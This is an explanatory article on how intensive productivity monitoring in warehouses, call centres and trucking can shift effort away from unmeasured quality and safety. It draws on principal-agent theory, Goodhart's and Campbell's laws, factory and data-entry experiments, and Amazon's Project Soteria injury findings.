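# How intensive productivity monitoring can degrade the work it measures

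## What productivity monitoring records and what it leaves out

Electronic performance monitoring is the use of devices or software to record, store and report what individual workers do. For example, scanners log every item a warehouse worker handles, phone systems time call-centre agents' calls, and units in trucks log driving hours. Employers use the records to plan shifts, train staff, set pay and decide whom to warn or dismiss. Factory managers timed workers with stopwatches in the 1880s, but software can time everybody all day without an observer. Economists, psychologists and safety researchers have studied what happens when an employer measures one part of a job and acts on the result, especially how this affects the parts that nobody measures.

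Kalischko and Riedl (2021), in *Electronic Performance Monitoring in the Digital Workplace*, trace the term "electronic performance monitoring" to "electronic work monitoring", which the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment defined in 1987 as the "computerized collection, storage, analysis, and reporting of information about employees' productive activities". Ravid, White and colleagues (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, use a wider definition that covers anything directly or indirectly related to job performance, so heart-rate bands and searches of private email also count.

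Productivity monitoring is narrower than workplace surveillance. In *Digital Surveillance of Workers* (2024), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, sorted 217 public comments on workplace surveillance by what employers were watching. In the report, monitoring for productivity means measuring how much work someone completes and whether they are on task, as when a supermarket times the beeps of a checkout scanner. Monitoring for performance means checking how well they did the work, as when a supervisor listens to a customer call. Many employers do both. The monitored metric is the number that the system records and the employer acts on, whether it measures productivity or performance.

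### What makes monitoring intensive

A shop that totals each assistant's weekly sales and a warehouse that times each scan both monitor performance, but a finding about one may not hold for the other. They differ in four ways, all of which Ravid and colleagues include in their typology under other names.

Monitoring systems differ in how finely they record work. A figure can describe a whole organisation, a department, a team or one person, and it can cover a week, an hour or a single item. Systems also differ in how often they record. They may collect data continuously or at intervals, and workers may see the figures at once or in a later summary. Devasheesh Bhave's call-centre study *The Invisible Eye?* (2014) measures frequency as the time between two consecutive assessments of the same employee.

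Monitoring systems also differ in who sees the record and how it is used. The record may be visible to the worker alone, a supervisor, head office, or everyone who walks past the noticeboard. Ravid and colleagues distinguish monitoring for development, which uses the figures for coaching, from monitoring for appraisal, which uses them to decide rewards and punishments. The same data can serve either purpose. Tomczak, Lanzo and Aguinis (2018), in *Evidence-based recommendations for employee performance monitoring*, describe software that emails employees a weekly report on how they spent their time at the computer. The report is meant to make people aware of their habits, but a manager can also use it to decide on a promotion or a reprimand.

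Monitoring is intensive when the record is detailed and continuous, managers can see it, and a bad figure has consequences for the worker. A system can have some of these features without the others. An airliner's cockpit voice recorder, for example, captures every word on the flight deck, but hardly anyone listens to the recording unless something goes wrong.

### Quotas, feedback and incentive pay

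Employers usually combine monitoring with quotas, feedback or incentive pay. A quota is the figure an employer demands, while the monitored metric is the figure the worker achieves. Feedback shows workers their own figures, and incentive pay ties money to them. An employer can use any of these practices without the others. Farms, for example, paid pickers by the basket long before sensors were used to track picking.

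Amazon's warehouses combine a record of each worker's speed, a target and feedback, backed by discipline. The fullest public description is the Senate HELP Committee's *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a hostile account written by the committee's majority staff under Senator Bernie Sanders. It relies on 135 interviews and on documents from workers, because Amazon handed over only 285 documents in eighteen months, but it also reproduces screens, internal papers and the company's own letters. Workers and company documents use "rate" for both the target and the worker's actual speed, so the staff distinguished "expected rate" from "actual rate". Many workers can see one or both on a screen. Hitting a higher rate brings no bonus, although some warehouses have run contests with small prizes, against company policy.

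Amazon denies having quotas. In 2020 it told members of Congress that it had "target performance expectations". It told the committee that it compares workers with others doing the same job at the same site, and that the slowest 5% can be disciplined. The committee's staff call the denial a word game. Amazon's distinction has some merit, since a standard that moves with the group is not a fixed number. But workers can still fall short of it, so for them it works much like a quota.

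Researchers have trouble separating the effects of recording work from those of other changes made at the same time. If a firm installs scanners, announces a target and starts posting rankings in the same month, and output and errors both rise, nobody can tell from the before-and-after figures whether the recording, the target or the rankings caused the increases.

### How common it is

Estimates of how common monitoring is depend heavily on whom the surveyors asked and what they counted. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers about software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* reports that 90% of the American managers worked at firms with monitoring tools, compared with an average of 67% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 32% in Japan.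 In the four European countries, an average of 35% worked at firms with tools that evaluate workers, by setting targets or by rewarding and sanctioning performance. Tracking work speed is only one of seven uses that the OECD classed as monitoring, alongside others such as tracking working time and location, and its definition includes software that collects data on workers without processing it. A firm with an electronic timesheet could therefore be counted in the same category as a warehouse that times every scan.

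The gap between countries is wider for more intrusive tools. In the United States, 55% of firms monitor workers' conversations and communications, compared with 6% in Europe and 8% in Japan, according to *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, a summary by TUAC, the trade unions' advisory body to the OECD.

Surveys of workers give lower figures. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one in 2024 and 2025 that represents the working-age population of every EU member state. According to its report, *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), 37% of workers have their hours logged automatically and 36% use cards that track when they enter, leave or move about. Employers monitor the activities of 14% by camera and the internet use of a similar share. Other forms of monitoring each reach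 around 10% or fewer.

Algorithmic management, in which software takes over part of a manager's job, is less common than monitoring in the same survey, as Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) also stress. Such software sets schedules for about 24% of workers and assigns tasks to 21%. Estimates of algorithmic management also depend on how it is defined, and the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) cites figures ranging from 14.5% of firms to 51.3% of workers. Monitoring is especially common among people who do professional work remotely through online platforms. WageIndicator's *Algorithmic control shapes platform work* (2026) reports a European survey in which three-quarters of such workers said their time was constantly tracked and half said their screens were monitored.

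Light monitoring is therefore common. None of these surveys measures how many people work under intensive monitoring, because none combines all four features. The closest figures come from the Joint Research Centre, which estimates that 7% of EU workers are subject to both physical tracking and automated direction of their work, and that 2% are subject to every main type of monitoring and algorithmic management.

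### Three workplaces and their metrics

The basic metric in Amazon warehouses is rate, the number of units a worker handles in an hour. Workers told the Senate HELP Committee that they were expected to reach rates as high as 350 items an hour for stowing in robotic shelving, 450 for picking from it and 600 for sealing small packages by machine. A worker who sealed 600 packages an hour would seal 5,400 in a ten-hour shift that included an hour's break.

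Takt time is a manufacturing term for the pace that meets customer demand, but at Amazon it means the seconds between one scan and the next. A timer at the workstation restarts with each scan. One worker had to average 13 seconds or less over his shift, including time he spent stretching, using the restroom or dealing with a faulty machine. A packer near St. Louis had a card that divided 37 seconds among the steps of her job, whether the box held one item or thirty.

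The remaining metric covers the time between tasks. Amazon logs "unknown idle time" when someone is inactive at the workstation, or logged off for 30 minutes in total, without a reason the company accepts. More than an hour of idle time in a shift becomes "time off task". In 2020 the company described a stricter rule that started the clock after any unplanned gap of five minutes between scans. In December 2023 the system recorded 48 minutes of idle time for a worker who explained that he had needed the restroom several times. His manager subtracted 14 minutes and gave him a written warning for the other 34.

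This is about as intensive as monitoring gets, judged by the four features. Managers can track idle time during the shift, and kiosks at some sites show workers their weekly rank. One packer got an on-screen message that she ranked 8th out of 63 that morning.

The standard metric in call centres is average handle time, the average number of minutes an agent spends on each call, including talking, hold time and the paperwork afterwards. The phone system calculates it automatically. In most centres, a supervisor or a program also scores recorded calls against a checklist that might cover the greeting, the script, the accuracy of the information and the agent's tone. Human scorers usually review only a sample, while software can score every call but makes errors of its own. A researcher quoted in GAO's *Digital Surveillance*, a follow-up from September 2025, pointed out that tone-recognition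 software could mark an agent down for not sounding cheerful when cheerfulness would be inappropriate.

**Vehicles.** An electronic logging device, or ELD, is wired to a truck's engine and records driving hours. US rules generally let a freight driver spend at most 11 hours at the wheel after 10 consecutive hours off duty. Drivers once filled in the log by hand, but the ELD starts counting when the truck moves. Employers also use satellite location tracking, routing apps, speed and braking sensors, and cameras that follow the driver's eyes, according to GAO. In an example from Tomczak and colleagues, the trucking company Ryder fitted driver-facing cameras and satellite tracking that record speeding, abrupt braking, unauthorised stops, fuel use and hours. The same equipment can monitor both productivity and safety, since it can show a manager that a driver is late and that he is looking at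 his phone.

### What the metrics leave out

Each of these numbers is a reading of something real. Each also has blind spots, and they are fairly specific.

| Monitored metric | What it registers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | Units handled per hour | Damage to the item, how the worker lifted it, how easily the next person can reach it |
| Takt time | Seconds between scans | The size of the order, a pause to clear a hazard |
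| Time off task | Minutes without recorded work | The reason, such as a jammed conveyor or a colleague who needed help |
| Average handle time | Minutes per call | Whether the caller's problem is solved, and whether the notes are any use to the next agent |
| Call score | Points on a checklist | Whatever the checklist omits, and every call that nobody scores |
| Logged hours | Time at the wheel | How tired the driver is, how carefully he drives |
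| Location | Position and progress along a route | Traffic, a blocked loading bay, the state of the goods on arrival |
| Camera and braking alerts | Eyes off the road, hard stops | Why the driver braked, and the dangers he avoided by looking ahead |

Quality here means the four things that recur in the right-hand column: accuracy (the right item in the box, the right answer on the phone), safety for the worker and anyone nearby, whether the customer's problem was solved, and the state in which the work reaches the next person. People GAO interviewed raised the last of these, saying that some tools don't record time spent reading, doing research or helping others.

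The call-centre case shows how large the difference can be. Suppose an agent could sort out a billing problem in one ten-minute call. If the caller instead gets a quick answer that doesn't work and rings back twice, the centre might handle three calls of four minutes each. Average handle time would fall from ten minutes to four, but the centre would spend twelve minutes on the customer instead of ten.

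Unmeasured quality is any part of the work's value that the monitored metric does not capture. Work rate does not measure accuracy, for example, but Amazon also counts errors, such as scanning the wrong item, and disciplines workers for them. How much error tracking offsets the pressure to work fast probably varies by site. One worker told the Senate HELP Committee that managers did not mind errors as long as the numbers were good, while another described a warehouse that projected the names of the most error-prone workers on a giant screen.

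A scan registers in a fraction of a second, but a strained back may take months to show, and a wrong item comes to light only when the customer opens the parcel. By then it can be hard to tell whose work was at fault. Employers therefore have later and less precise information about injuries and errors than about work rate.

### Principals, agents and two laws about measures

Economists call this a principal-agent problem: a principal wants work done, and an agent does it and chooses how. Stephen Ross gave an early formal statement of it in "The Economic Theory of Agency" (1973). The problem arises because the two want somewhat different things and the principal cannot see everything the agent does. Monitoring lets the principal see more, but only what a device can detect. The agent need not be lazy or dishonest. A picker might skip the careful lift because she is responding to her manager's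 repeated questions about her rate.

Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, wrote in "Problems of Monetary Management" (1975) that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. He was writing about the money supply. Most people know Goodhart's law in the wording of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, from a 1997 article on audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

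The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in "Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change" (1976) that the more people rely on a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more likely it is to be corrupted and to distort the process it was meant to track. He gave school tests as one example. Scores may be a fair measure of learning under ordinary teaching, but once teachers aim at the scores, they become a less accurate measure and the teaching gets worse.

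Campbell's law therefore goes further than Goodhart's. Goodhart's law covers the case where Amazon can no longer identify its good packers by their rate, and so loses information. Campbell's law also covers the case where the packing itself gets worse, which harms customers and workers. Both laws describe only a tendency. They don't specify how large the effect is or how it arises, and an employer can't use them to predict which jobs will suffer.

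## Why effort moves toward what is measured

Most jobs have several parts, and attention a worker gives to one part is unavailable for the others. If the employer rewards one part, the worker has a reason to shift effort toward it. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) developed this idea into what economists call the multitask model. Economists can use the model to work out how far effort will shift and when an employer would do better to offer no reward, which Goodhart's and Campbell's laws leave open.

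Their first example, like one of Campbell's, was school tests. Critics of plans to pay teachers by their pupils' scores feared that curiosity, creative thinking and writing would suffer. Earlier principal-agent models could not represent this objection because they gave the agent only one task. In those models, the main drawback of performance pay was risk, because a noisy measure makes income uncertain and a cautious worker wants extra pay to accept that uncertainty. Risk alone could not explain why so many firms pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and workers who respond strongly to incentives.

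### The multitask model

Suppose a worker divides her effort between two tasks, putting t₁ into one her employer can measure and t₂ into one the employer can't. The work is worth B(t₁, t₂) to the employer and causes the worker C(t₁, t₂) in fatigue and trouble. The employer sees only a noisy reading of t₁, and pays a fixed sum plus α for each unit of that reading. If α is zero, the worker gets a plain salary.

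She increases t₁ until the burden of one more unit equals the α it earns. Nobody pays her for t₂, so she stops at the point where more of it would become a burden. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume this point is above zero because most people will do some work willingly.

What happens to t₂ when α goes up depends on C₁₂, the amount by which extra effort on one task raises the cost of extra effort on the other. If C₁₂ is positive, the tasks are substitutes. For example, a packer who speeds up finds it harder to check each label, so a higher α brings more t₁ and less t₂. For each unit that t₁ gains, t₂ loses C₁₂/C₂₂ units, where C₂₂ is the rate at which further units of unmeasured effort become more costly. (C₁₁ is the same thing for measured effort.) The employer's best choice is then

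α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on each task. The divisor accounts for risk, as in the older argument, with r for the worker's dislike of risk and σ² for the noise in the measure. The first bracket, which is new, is the value of one more unit of measured effort minus the value of the unmeasured effort it displaces.

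If each unit of measured effort displaces half a unit of unmeasured effort, and a unit of either is worth £10, an employer with a perfectly accurate measure should pay £5 per measured unit. The older models would have recommended the full £10. If unmeasured effort is worth more than £20 a unit, the calculated rate is negative, so the employer would want to pay people to do less of the measured work, even though it is useful. Workers could collect that payment by hiding some of their output, so in practice the best incentive is zero.

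Better sensors don't solve this problem. A scanner that times every pick to the second brings σ² close to zero, which removes the objection about risk, but the displaced effort remains in the first bracket.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's starkest case is a builder who renovates a house. The homeowner can tell whether he finishes on time but can't measure his courtesy, attention to detail or advice, and the job is worthless without some of these. The builder will happily work a certain number of hours for a fixed fee and doesn't mind how he divides them, so the homeowner can ask for a sensible split. If the homeowner adds a bonus for speed, the builder loses part of it with every hour of careful work, so he spends no time on care and the job is worthless. A fixed fee is therefore best, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this is why home renovation contracts rarely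 reward timely completion while commercial building contracts often do, since commercial buyers are better able to specify and check quality.

The result is this extreme because the builder doesn't care which of the two kinds of work he does, so he would abandon careful work for a penny. A builder who took some pride in his joinery would give up only a little care for a small bonus, and more as the bonus grew, so a small bonus might be worth paying.

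Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, reached a related conclusion with a model in which the agent's circumstances change and effort that raises the measure does not always raise value to the same extent. Imagine a picker who handles both socks and wine glasses. Hurrying improves her rate equally with either item, but it makes her work more valuable only with the socks, because when she hurries with the glasses they break. She knows which item she is handling, but the system counts both alike, so a strong incentive makes her hurry with the glasses too.

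Baker showed that contracts of this kind generally fall short of the ideal, even when the agent doesn't mind risk, and that the best contract depends on how the measure relates to the employer's objective. The correlation that matters is between effort's effect on the measure and its effect on value. A warehouse's fastest pickers may well be its best, so rate and value go together across the workforce, but paying for rate could still do harm.

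The multitask argument rests on three assumptions. The first is that effort is limited, or at least gets harder to exert as the agent exerts more of it. The second is that putting more effort into one task makes the other harder. The third is that the agent responds to the metric. This is true almost by definition for an AI model trained to raise a score, but it has to be tested for people.

### A worked example

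Suppose a worker divides her effort between the measured part of her job, a, and the rest, b, with a + b = 1, and the value of her work is √a + √b. The square roots represent diminishing returns. For example, a first quick check catches the worst mistakes, and each further check catches fewer. The best split is a = b = 0.5, which gives a value of 1.41. At that split, the employer records only √a, or 0.71.

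Now suppose the worker gives the unmeasured part a weight w, which is less than 1, and maximises √a + w√b. Setting the marginal gains equal gives b/a = w², so a = 1/(1 + w²). If w is 0.1, a is about 0.99. The recorded score rises 41%, but the true value falls 23%, from 1.41 to 1.09. If w is 0.5, a is 0.8, the score rises 26% and the value falls only 5%.

| Weight on the unmeasured part | Share of effort on the measured part | Recorded score | True value | Extra total effort needed to make up the loss |
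|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.71 | 1.41 | none |
| 0.91 | 55% | up 5% | down 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 80% | up 26% | down 5% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 99% | up 41% | down 23% | 67% |
| 0 | 100% | up 41% | down 29% | 100% |

The score rises whenever she shifts effort toward the recorded work, so an employer who looks only at the score will think the scheme is working, however much value is lost. The losses are very uneven. The first small shift loses almost no value, because at the even split, moving a little effort from b to a adds about as much value as it removes. In the last shift, when the weight drops from 0.1 to zero, the value falls by another six percentage points while the recorded score barely changes.

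The weights can be read as reflecting the strength of the incentive. Suppose the worker cares about the true value of her work, and the employer adds a reward for the recorded score. If the reward is a tenth as strong as her own concern, the relative weight on the unmeasured part is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. If the reward matches her concern, the weight is 0.5. The weight falls to 0.1 when the reward is nine times as strong as her concern.

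So in this example a weak incentive is better than none if it makes her work even slightly harder overall. An employer who offers the weak reward comes out ahead with 1% more total effort, while one who offers the strongest reward needs 67% more. The builder's case differs because he did not care about quality himself and his job was worthless without it. In this example, even total neglect leaves 71% of the value.

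### Weak incentives and divided jobs

Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude from the formula that the harder it is to measure one activity, the weaker the incentive should be on any other activity that competes with it for the worker's time. An employer who follows this advice gives up some output to protect quality. Employers who can check quality cheaply don't have to, and Holmstrom and Milgrom note that manufacturers who pay by the piece often inspect the work as well.

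Their other remedy is to put the easily measured tasks into one job that pays for results and the rest into another that pays a fixed wage. A school could have one teacher for basic skills and another for higher-order thinking. This works only if the tasks can be separated. A warehouse can employ different people to pack boxes and to check them, but it can't make one worker responsible for how fast a box is lifted and another for how safely.

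Some actual pay arrangements fit the theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to hamburger chains, which at the time owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid at most 10% of sales in royalties and kept the remainder, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit reward for sales or profit. On the multitask account, franchisees can have strong incentives because they own the restaurant and lose money if they run it down, whereas the company would bear that loss if a salaried manager with the same incentives did so. But firms chose these contracts for many reasons, and the comparison doesn't measure how anyone worked.

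### Does watching alone shift effort?

In the multitask model, workers shift effort toward measured tasks because they are paid for them. Many monitoring systems don't pay for good results. An Amazon packer who beats her rate gets no bonus, though she may fear discipline if she falls behind. So it matters whether people shift their effort merely because someone is watching part of their work.

*The Effects of Monitoring Individual and Group Performance* (1995) describes an experiment designed to isolate this. Volunteers in a group setting worked on two different tasks for 90 minutes and were told to do as well as possible on each. When supervisors periodically checked each person's output on one task, people produced more on that task at the expense of the other. When supervisors checked only the group's output, performance on the two tasks was the same, whichever one they checked. The volunteers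 saw that a supervisor could learn little about any individual from a group total. Concern about evaluation seems to have shifted their effort as pay does in the model, since the experiment was meant to exclude the effect of rewards and punishments.

In *Effects of supervisory monitoring on productivity and quality of performance*, Brewer and Ridgway (1998) extended the design to quality. In their first experiment, supervisors periodically monitored people on one or both of two tasks, and the researchers also varied whether anyone could tell whose output was whose. Where the monitoring seemed to be about quantity, people produced more on the monitored task but did less and worse work on the unmonitored one. In a second experiment comparing several ways of monitoring, these effects were strongest when the supervisor explicitly stressed quantity.

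Brewer and Ridgway also combined quantity and quality into a single measure. Monitoring lowered this measure even though it raised output on the monitored task. They think people changed how they balanced speed and accuracy. Besides neglecting one task for another, a worker can do the same task faster and less carefully.

Stanton and Julian (2002), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on quality and quantity of performance*, studied the same tradeoff with a computer in place of the supervisor. Personnel Today's *Big Brother technique does not bring best results* (2001) outlines Stanton's trials. He told volunteers that the system was monitoring both the quality and the quantity of their work, and cues during the tasks showed which it was observing at that moment. The volunteers concentrated on whichever was cued, and their performance on the other fell.

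An employer who starts to monitor either speed or quality should therefore expect to lose some of the other. These findings all come from short laboratory sessions with volunteers, who had no job to lose and no colleagues to let down. They are decent evidence that people pay more attention to whatever is monitored, but it would be rash to assume the effect is the same size in a warehouse.

### A bonus for output in Chinese factories

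To test the multitask model at work, researchers need to measure what the employer can't. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, did this by hiring secret inspectors. Between 2009 and 2012, the researchers ran nine sessions in five factories in Fujian, in south-east China, with 126 workers who did jobs such as packing wall clocks and wedging components into clock modules. The factories recorded how much each worker produced, but they inspected at most 5% of the goods and didn't record who had made the faulty ones, so workers risked little by being careless. The secret inspectors checked every item out of the workers' sight and recorded who had made it.

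Each session began with a baseline period, usually a day. The researchers then gave half the workers a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target, set on average 24% above normal output. The bonus was about 40% of base pay. The other workers got a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. The next day the groups swapped.

Hourly output was 16% higher under the bonus than under the encouraging letter. Quality fell, but the size of the drop is less clear. Hong and colleagues estimate that the defect rate rose by 72%, based on a regression on its logarithm. About a quarter of the hourly records contained no defects, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added a tiny constant to every record. They report that the result holds with other constants, but percentages calculated this way are hard to interpret. In the raw averages, workers made 1.2% of all possible mistakes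 in hours without a bonus and 1.6% in hours with one, an increase of a third that narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Even after subtracting defects, output rose, so whether the bonus was a mistake depends on what a defect costs. A badly folded instruction sheet is cheap to fix, and an employer might accept a few more of them for 16% more alarms, but the same increase in defective brakes would be much harder to justify.

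The effect also depended heavily on how the factory already paid its workers. Among those on a flat hourly wage, the bonus raised output by 29% and the estimated defect rate by 97%. Among those already on piece rates, output rose by less than 4% and defects did not change significantly. In the journal version, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) report the tradeoff as statistically significant only for the flat-wage workers.

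The researchers think piece-rate workers were already near the limit of what they could produce. This is sensible, but under the researchers' own model, piece rates should already have pushed those workers toward speed. The workers may have started working less carefully long before the researchers arrived. Their steady defect rate is therefore weak evidence that piece rates are harmless.

The encouraging letter raised output by about 9% over the baseline, with no statistically detectable increase in defects. Workers evidently had some slack and could go faster for a day without cutting corners. Defects rose with the bonus, which gave workers a reason to sacrifice quality for output.

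### Checking errors in a data-entry office

Pay in the Fujian factories depended only on quantity. In *The Consequences of a Piece Rate on Quantity and Quality*, Heywood, Siebert and Wei (2013) asked what happens when the employer also checks for errors and deducts pay for them. They set up a four-week internship through a real data-processing company in Shenzhen, where students typed survey questionnaires into a computer. Another firm had already entered and checked the same questionnaires, so a program could count nearly every mistake.

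The researchers randomly selected 60 students from more than 200 applicants and randomly assigned them to a morning or an afternoon shift. Each day, supervisors checked half of the morning workers and a tenth of the afternoon workers. For the first seven days, everyone earned 50 yuan a day, and workers got a reprimand if a check found mistakes. For the remaining days, everyone earned 1.2 yuan per questionnaire, and workers lost money if a check found mistakes. Someone who entered 50 questionnaires with a 4% error rate would earn 60 yuan if unchecked and 56.40 yuan if checked.

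| Share of workers checked each day | Words a day, daily wage | Words a day, piece rate | Error rate, daily wage | Error rate, piece rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (afternoon shift) | 14,200 | 15,900 | 3.54% | 3.69% |
| 50% (morning shift) | 11,300 | 12,200 | 3.54% | 3.37% |

With few checks, people typed more under the piece rate and made slightly more mistakes, as critics of piece rates would expect. With frequent checks, they typed somewhat more and made slightly fewer mistakes. Practice may explain part of the gain in output, because the piece rate always came second. But practice should have helped both shifts, so it can't easily explain why errors rose in one and fell in the other. The resulting gap of 0.32 percentage points is small, a little under a tenth of the error rate, but the money at stake was also small. For the worker in the example, more frequent checking raised the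 expected daily deduction from 0.36 yuan to 1.80.

Among students paid a daily wage, those who were checked frequently typed 20% fewer words than the others and were no more accurate. Heywood and colleagues conclude that checking discouraged people when no money depended on it. That may be right, but all the frequently checked students worked in the morning and all the others in the afternoon, so the time of day could explain some of the difference.

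Heywood and colleagues take the overall result as support for the economist Edward Lazear's point that a pay formula between two extremes can strike the right balance between speed and accuracy. A typist paid by the page will type too fast, and one fined heavily for every error will type too slowly. Lazear's point holds as long as the employer can find the errors. It helps less with strained backs and tired drivers, which an employer can't detect by checking the work against a corrected copy.

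### When quality does not fall

Many researchers have looked for the tradeoff and failed to find it. Hong and colleagues, whose own results support the model, describe the earlier evidence as mixed and the effects as small. Several of those earlier results make sense because the studies did not meet all of the model's assumptions.

Sometimes the tasks are complements, so that effort on one makes the other easier. C₁₂ is then negative, which turns the subtraction in the formula into an addition, and the employer should reward the measured task more strongly than if the other did not exist. A call-centre agent who learns the billing system properly will probably give quicker and better answers. Teaching may be similar. Hong and colleagues cite experiments in Kenya and India in which performance pay for teachers raised pupils' results on the rewarded measures without lowering them on the unrewarded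 ones. This is evidence against the critics Holmstrom and Milgrom began with, at least for those schools, although teachers with effort to spare would produce the same pattern.

Other workers care about quality for its own sake, which in the worked example means a weight closer to 1. The Shenzhen students rated how meaningful they found the work on a scale from 0 to 4. Each extra point was associated with an error rate 0.18 percentage points lower and nearly 700 more words a day, although diligent students may just be more inclined to call their work meaningful. Hong and colleagues also mention an experiment by Hossain and Li in which workers who received a high piece rate improved quality even though nobody was paying for it, apparently to return the favour.

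When quality did not fall in the studies they review, the most common reason is that the employer could see it. Lazear's study of windscreen fitters found large gains from piece rates, but the fitters had to redo faulty installations at their own cost. Hossain and List ran a similar bonus experiment in one of the Fujian factories, on tasks where managers could observe quality, and found no loss of quality. When Chetty, Saez and Sandor paid referees of an economics journal to send in their reports on time, their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, were as good as before, but their anonymous reports to the authors got slightly shorter.

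In *Carrots That Look Like Sticks*, Al‐Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2015) went further and found that people did *better* work under a piece rate than under a flat wage. Their explanation is that new workers don't know how well the employer can check quality. Paying by the piece would be foolish without such checks, so workers take the offer of a piece rate as a sign that someone will inspect their work, and they take more care. Hong and colleagues caution that some of the experiments in this literature used temporary or irregular workers, which limits what they can show about ordinary jobs. This matters here because new workers can most easily keep believing that their work will be inspected. A packer who has sent out careless boxes for a year and never heard about one has a fair idea of how closely the work is checked.

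## Working pace and injury in warehouses

When an employer times one part of a job, workers may give up some safety to keep the time down. The speed-safety tradeoff is any rise in injuries or accidents that comes with a faster pace of work. Amazon is a useful case because both its own analysts and regulators have examined the question there. The analysts used data on hundreds of thousands of workers and disagreed with each other. The regulators argued the question before a judge and lost their case.

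### How a fast pace could hurt someone

The injuries in dispute are mostly musculoskeletal disorders, meaning damage to muscles, tendons, nerves or joints, often from repeated strain. Harrison, Rempel and Harris Adamson (2022), three specialists whom Washington State hired for its case against Amazon, explain in their sworn *Declaration* that a tired muscle needs time to recover. If the worker has to carry on, she changes her posture and movements, and other muscles take over loads they aren't suited to. A faster pace adds repetitions and gives muscles less time to recover between them.

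Ergonomists assess lifting jobs with an equation from NIOSH, the US government's research institute for workplace safety. The equation multiplies a limit of 51 pounds, for an ideal lift, by a series of fractions that get smaller the further the worker reaches, the more she twists and the more often she lifts. Above 15 lifts a minute, the fraction for frequency is zero, so the recommended weight limit is zero too. Ergonomists measured several jobs at Amazon's warehouse in Kent, near Seattle, in the winter of 2021–22.

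| Job at Kent | Lifts a minute | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking boxes on pallets | 10.6 on average | 8 for items up to 2.5 pounds, 3 for items of 7.5 pounds |
| Unloading trailers with a machine | 15.6 on average | No load is acceptable at this pace |
| Scanning outgoing packages | 19 on average | 15, if everything else about the lift is ideal |
| Loading trailers | 12 to 15 | No load is acceptable for more than an hour |

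Amazon presented the unloading machine as a safety improvement. According to Harrison and colleagues, the machine removed some awkward postures, introduced others and greatly sped up the work.

The equation is a guideline for strain. A job that exceeds its limit may be dangerous, but the equation doesn't show how many more people the job injures. The specialists were working for one side in a lawsuit. Still, they measured the pace directly, which most people who argue about Amazon's warehouses have not done.

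Pace could also cause injuries by making workers skip safe technique. Amazon shows its staff videos on how to lift. One worker told the Senate HELP Committee's staff that lifting a box as the videos recommend could take two minutes, and that nobody had that long. Another said that people who followed the method couldn't hit their rate, and that everyone knew it. This resembles the multitask model, with careful lifting as the unmeasured task, except that a careless lift hurts the worker herself, which gives her a reason to take care. She may still rush, because a written warning could come this week, while a back injury might take years to develop or never happen.

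Rest can also conflict with meeting the metrics. When screens at Amazon's Kent site prompted workers to stretch, some complained to the site's safety committee that stretching counted against their rate or as time off task. Harrison and colleagues also note that ten-hour shifts, with compulsory overtime in some jobs, are longer than the shifts standard risk-assessment tools are designed for.

### The fear of a write-up

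Stress may be a further cause. The sociologist Robert Karasek proposed the demand-control model in "Job Demands, Job Decision Latitude, and Mental Strain" (1979), arguing that heavy demands do the most damage when people have little say over how they meet them. A surgeon and a picker may both work under great pressure, but the surgeon makes many of her own decisions. Karasek tested the model on national surveys from Sweden and the United States and found that mental strain was associated with the combination of high demands and low control.

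A picker in one of Amazon's robotic warehouses has very little control over the work. Software chooses the item, and a robot brings the shelf. Karasek was writing about mental strain, but Harrison and colleagues argue that penalising people for falling behind their co-workers creates stress that raises the risk of musculoskeletal disorders, independently of the physical load. Stress could plausibly do this by keeping muscles tense or by making people hurry and put off resting.

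If speed itself causes the injuries, the warehouse has to slow down, hire more people or redesign the job to prevent them. If fear of discipline causes many of them, the employer could prevent those by dropping the warnings, and might lose little output. Amazon's data bear on both possibilities because the company stopped disciplining people for slowness for several months in 2020.

### Project Soteria

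From mid-March 2020, the total injury rate in Amazon's US warehouses fell to 40% below its 2019 level. For eight weeks that year, the company's rate was below the latest available industry average, which had never happened before. Amazon set up a team called Project Soteria to find out why. The Senate HELP Committee's majority staff obtained several of the team's reports.

The team analysed more than 4 million data points on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks, and looked for the effects of 42 variables. The variables most closely associated with injury were the number of orders at the site, the number of products a worker processed per hour, and the total weight the worker lifted. People with a previous injury were also more likely to have another.

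At some sites, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first write-up for slowness and more than doubled after a second write-up or a final warning. The team suggested that stress and fear of dismissal explained the increase.

An alternative explanation is that injuries lead to write-ups, because people in pain slow down and Amazon writes up its slowest workers. A picker with a sore shoulder might fall behind one week, get a warning the next and only report the injury in the third. Harrison and colleagues surveyed 51 workers at Kent, and 18 reported pain in the previous week. Ten of the 18 said the pain made it at least somewhat difficult to keep up. The survey is tiny, but it makes this explanation hard to dismiss.

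March 2020 provides a better test because Amazon changed its policy for all workers, including healthy ones. It stopped monitoring rates in early March and paused automatic write-ups two weeks later. Idle time rose, which the team thought let workers break up long stretches of fast work. The team concluded that the pause in write-ups had helped reduce injuries.

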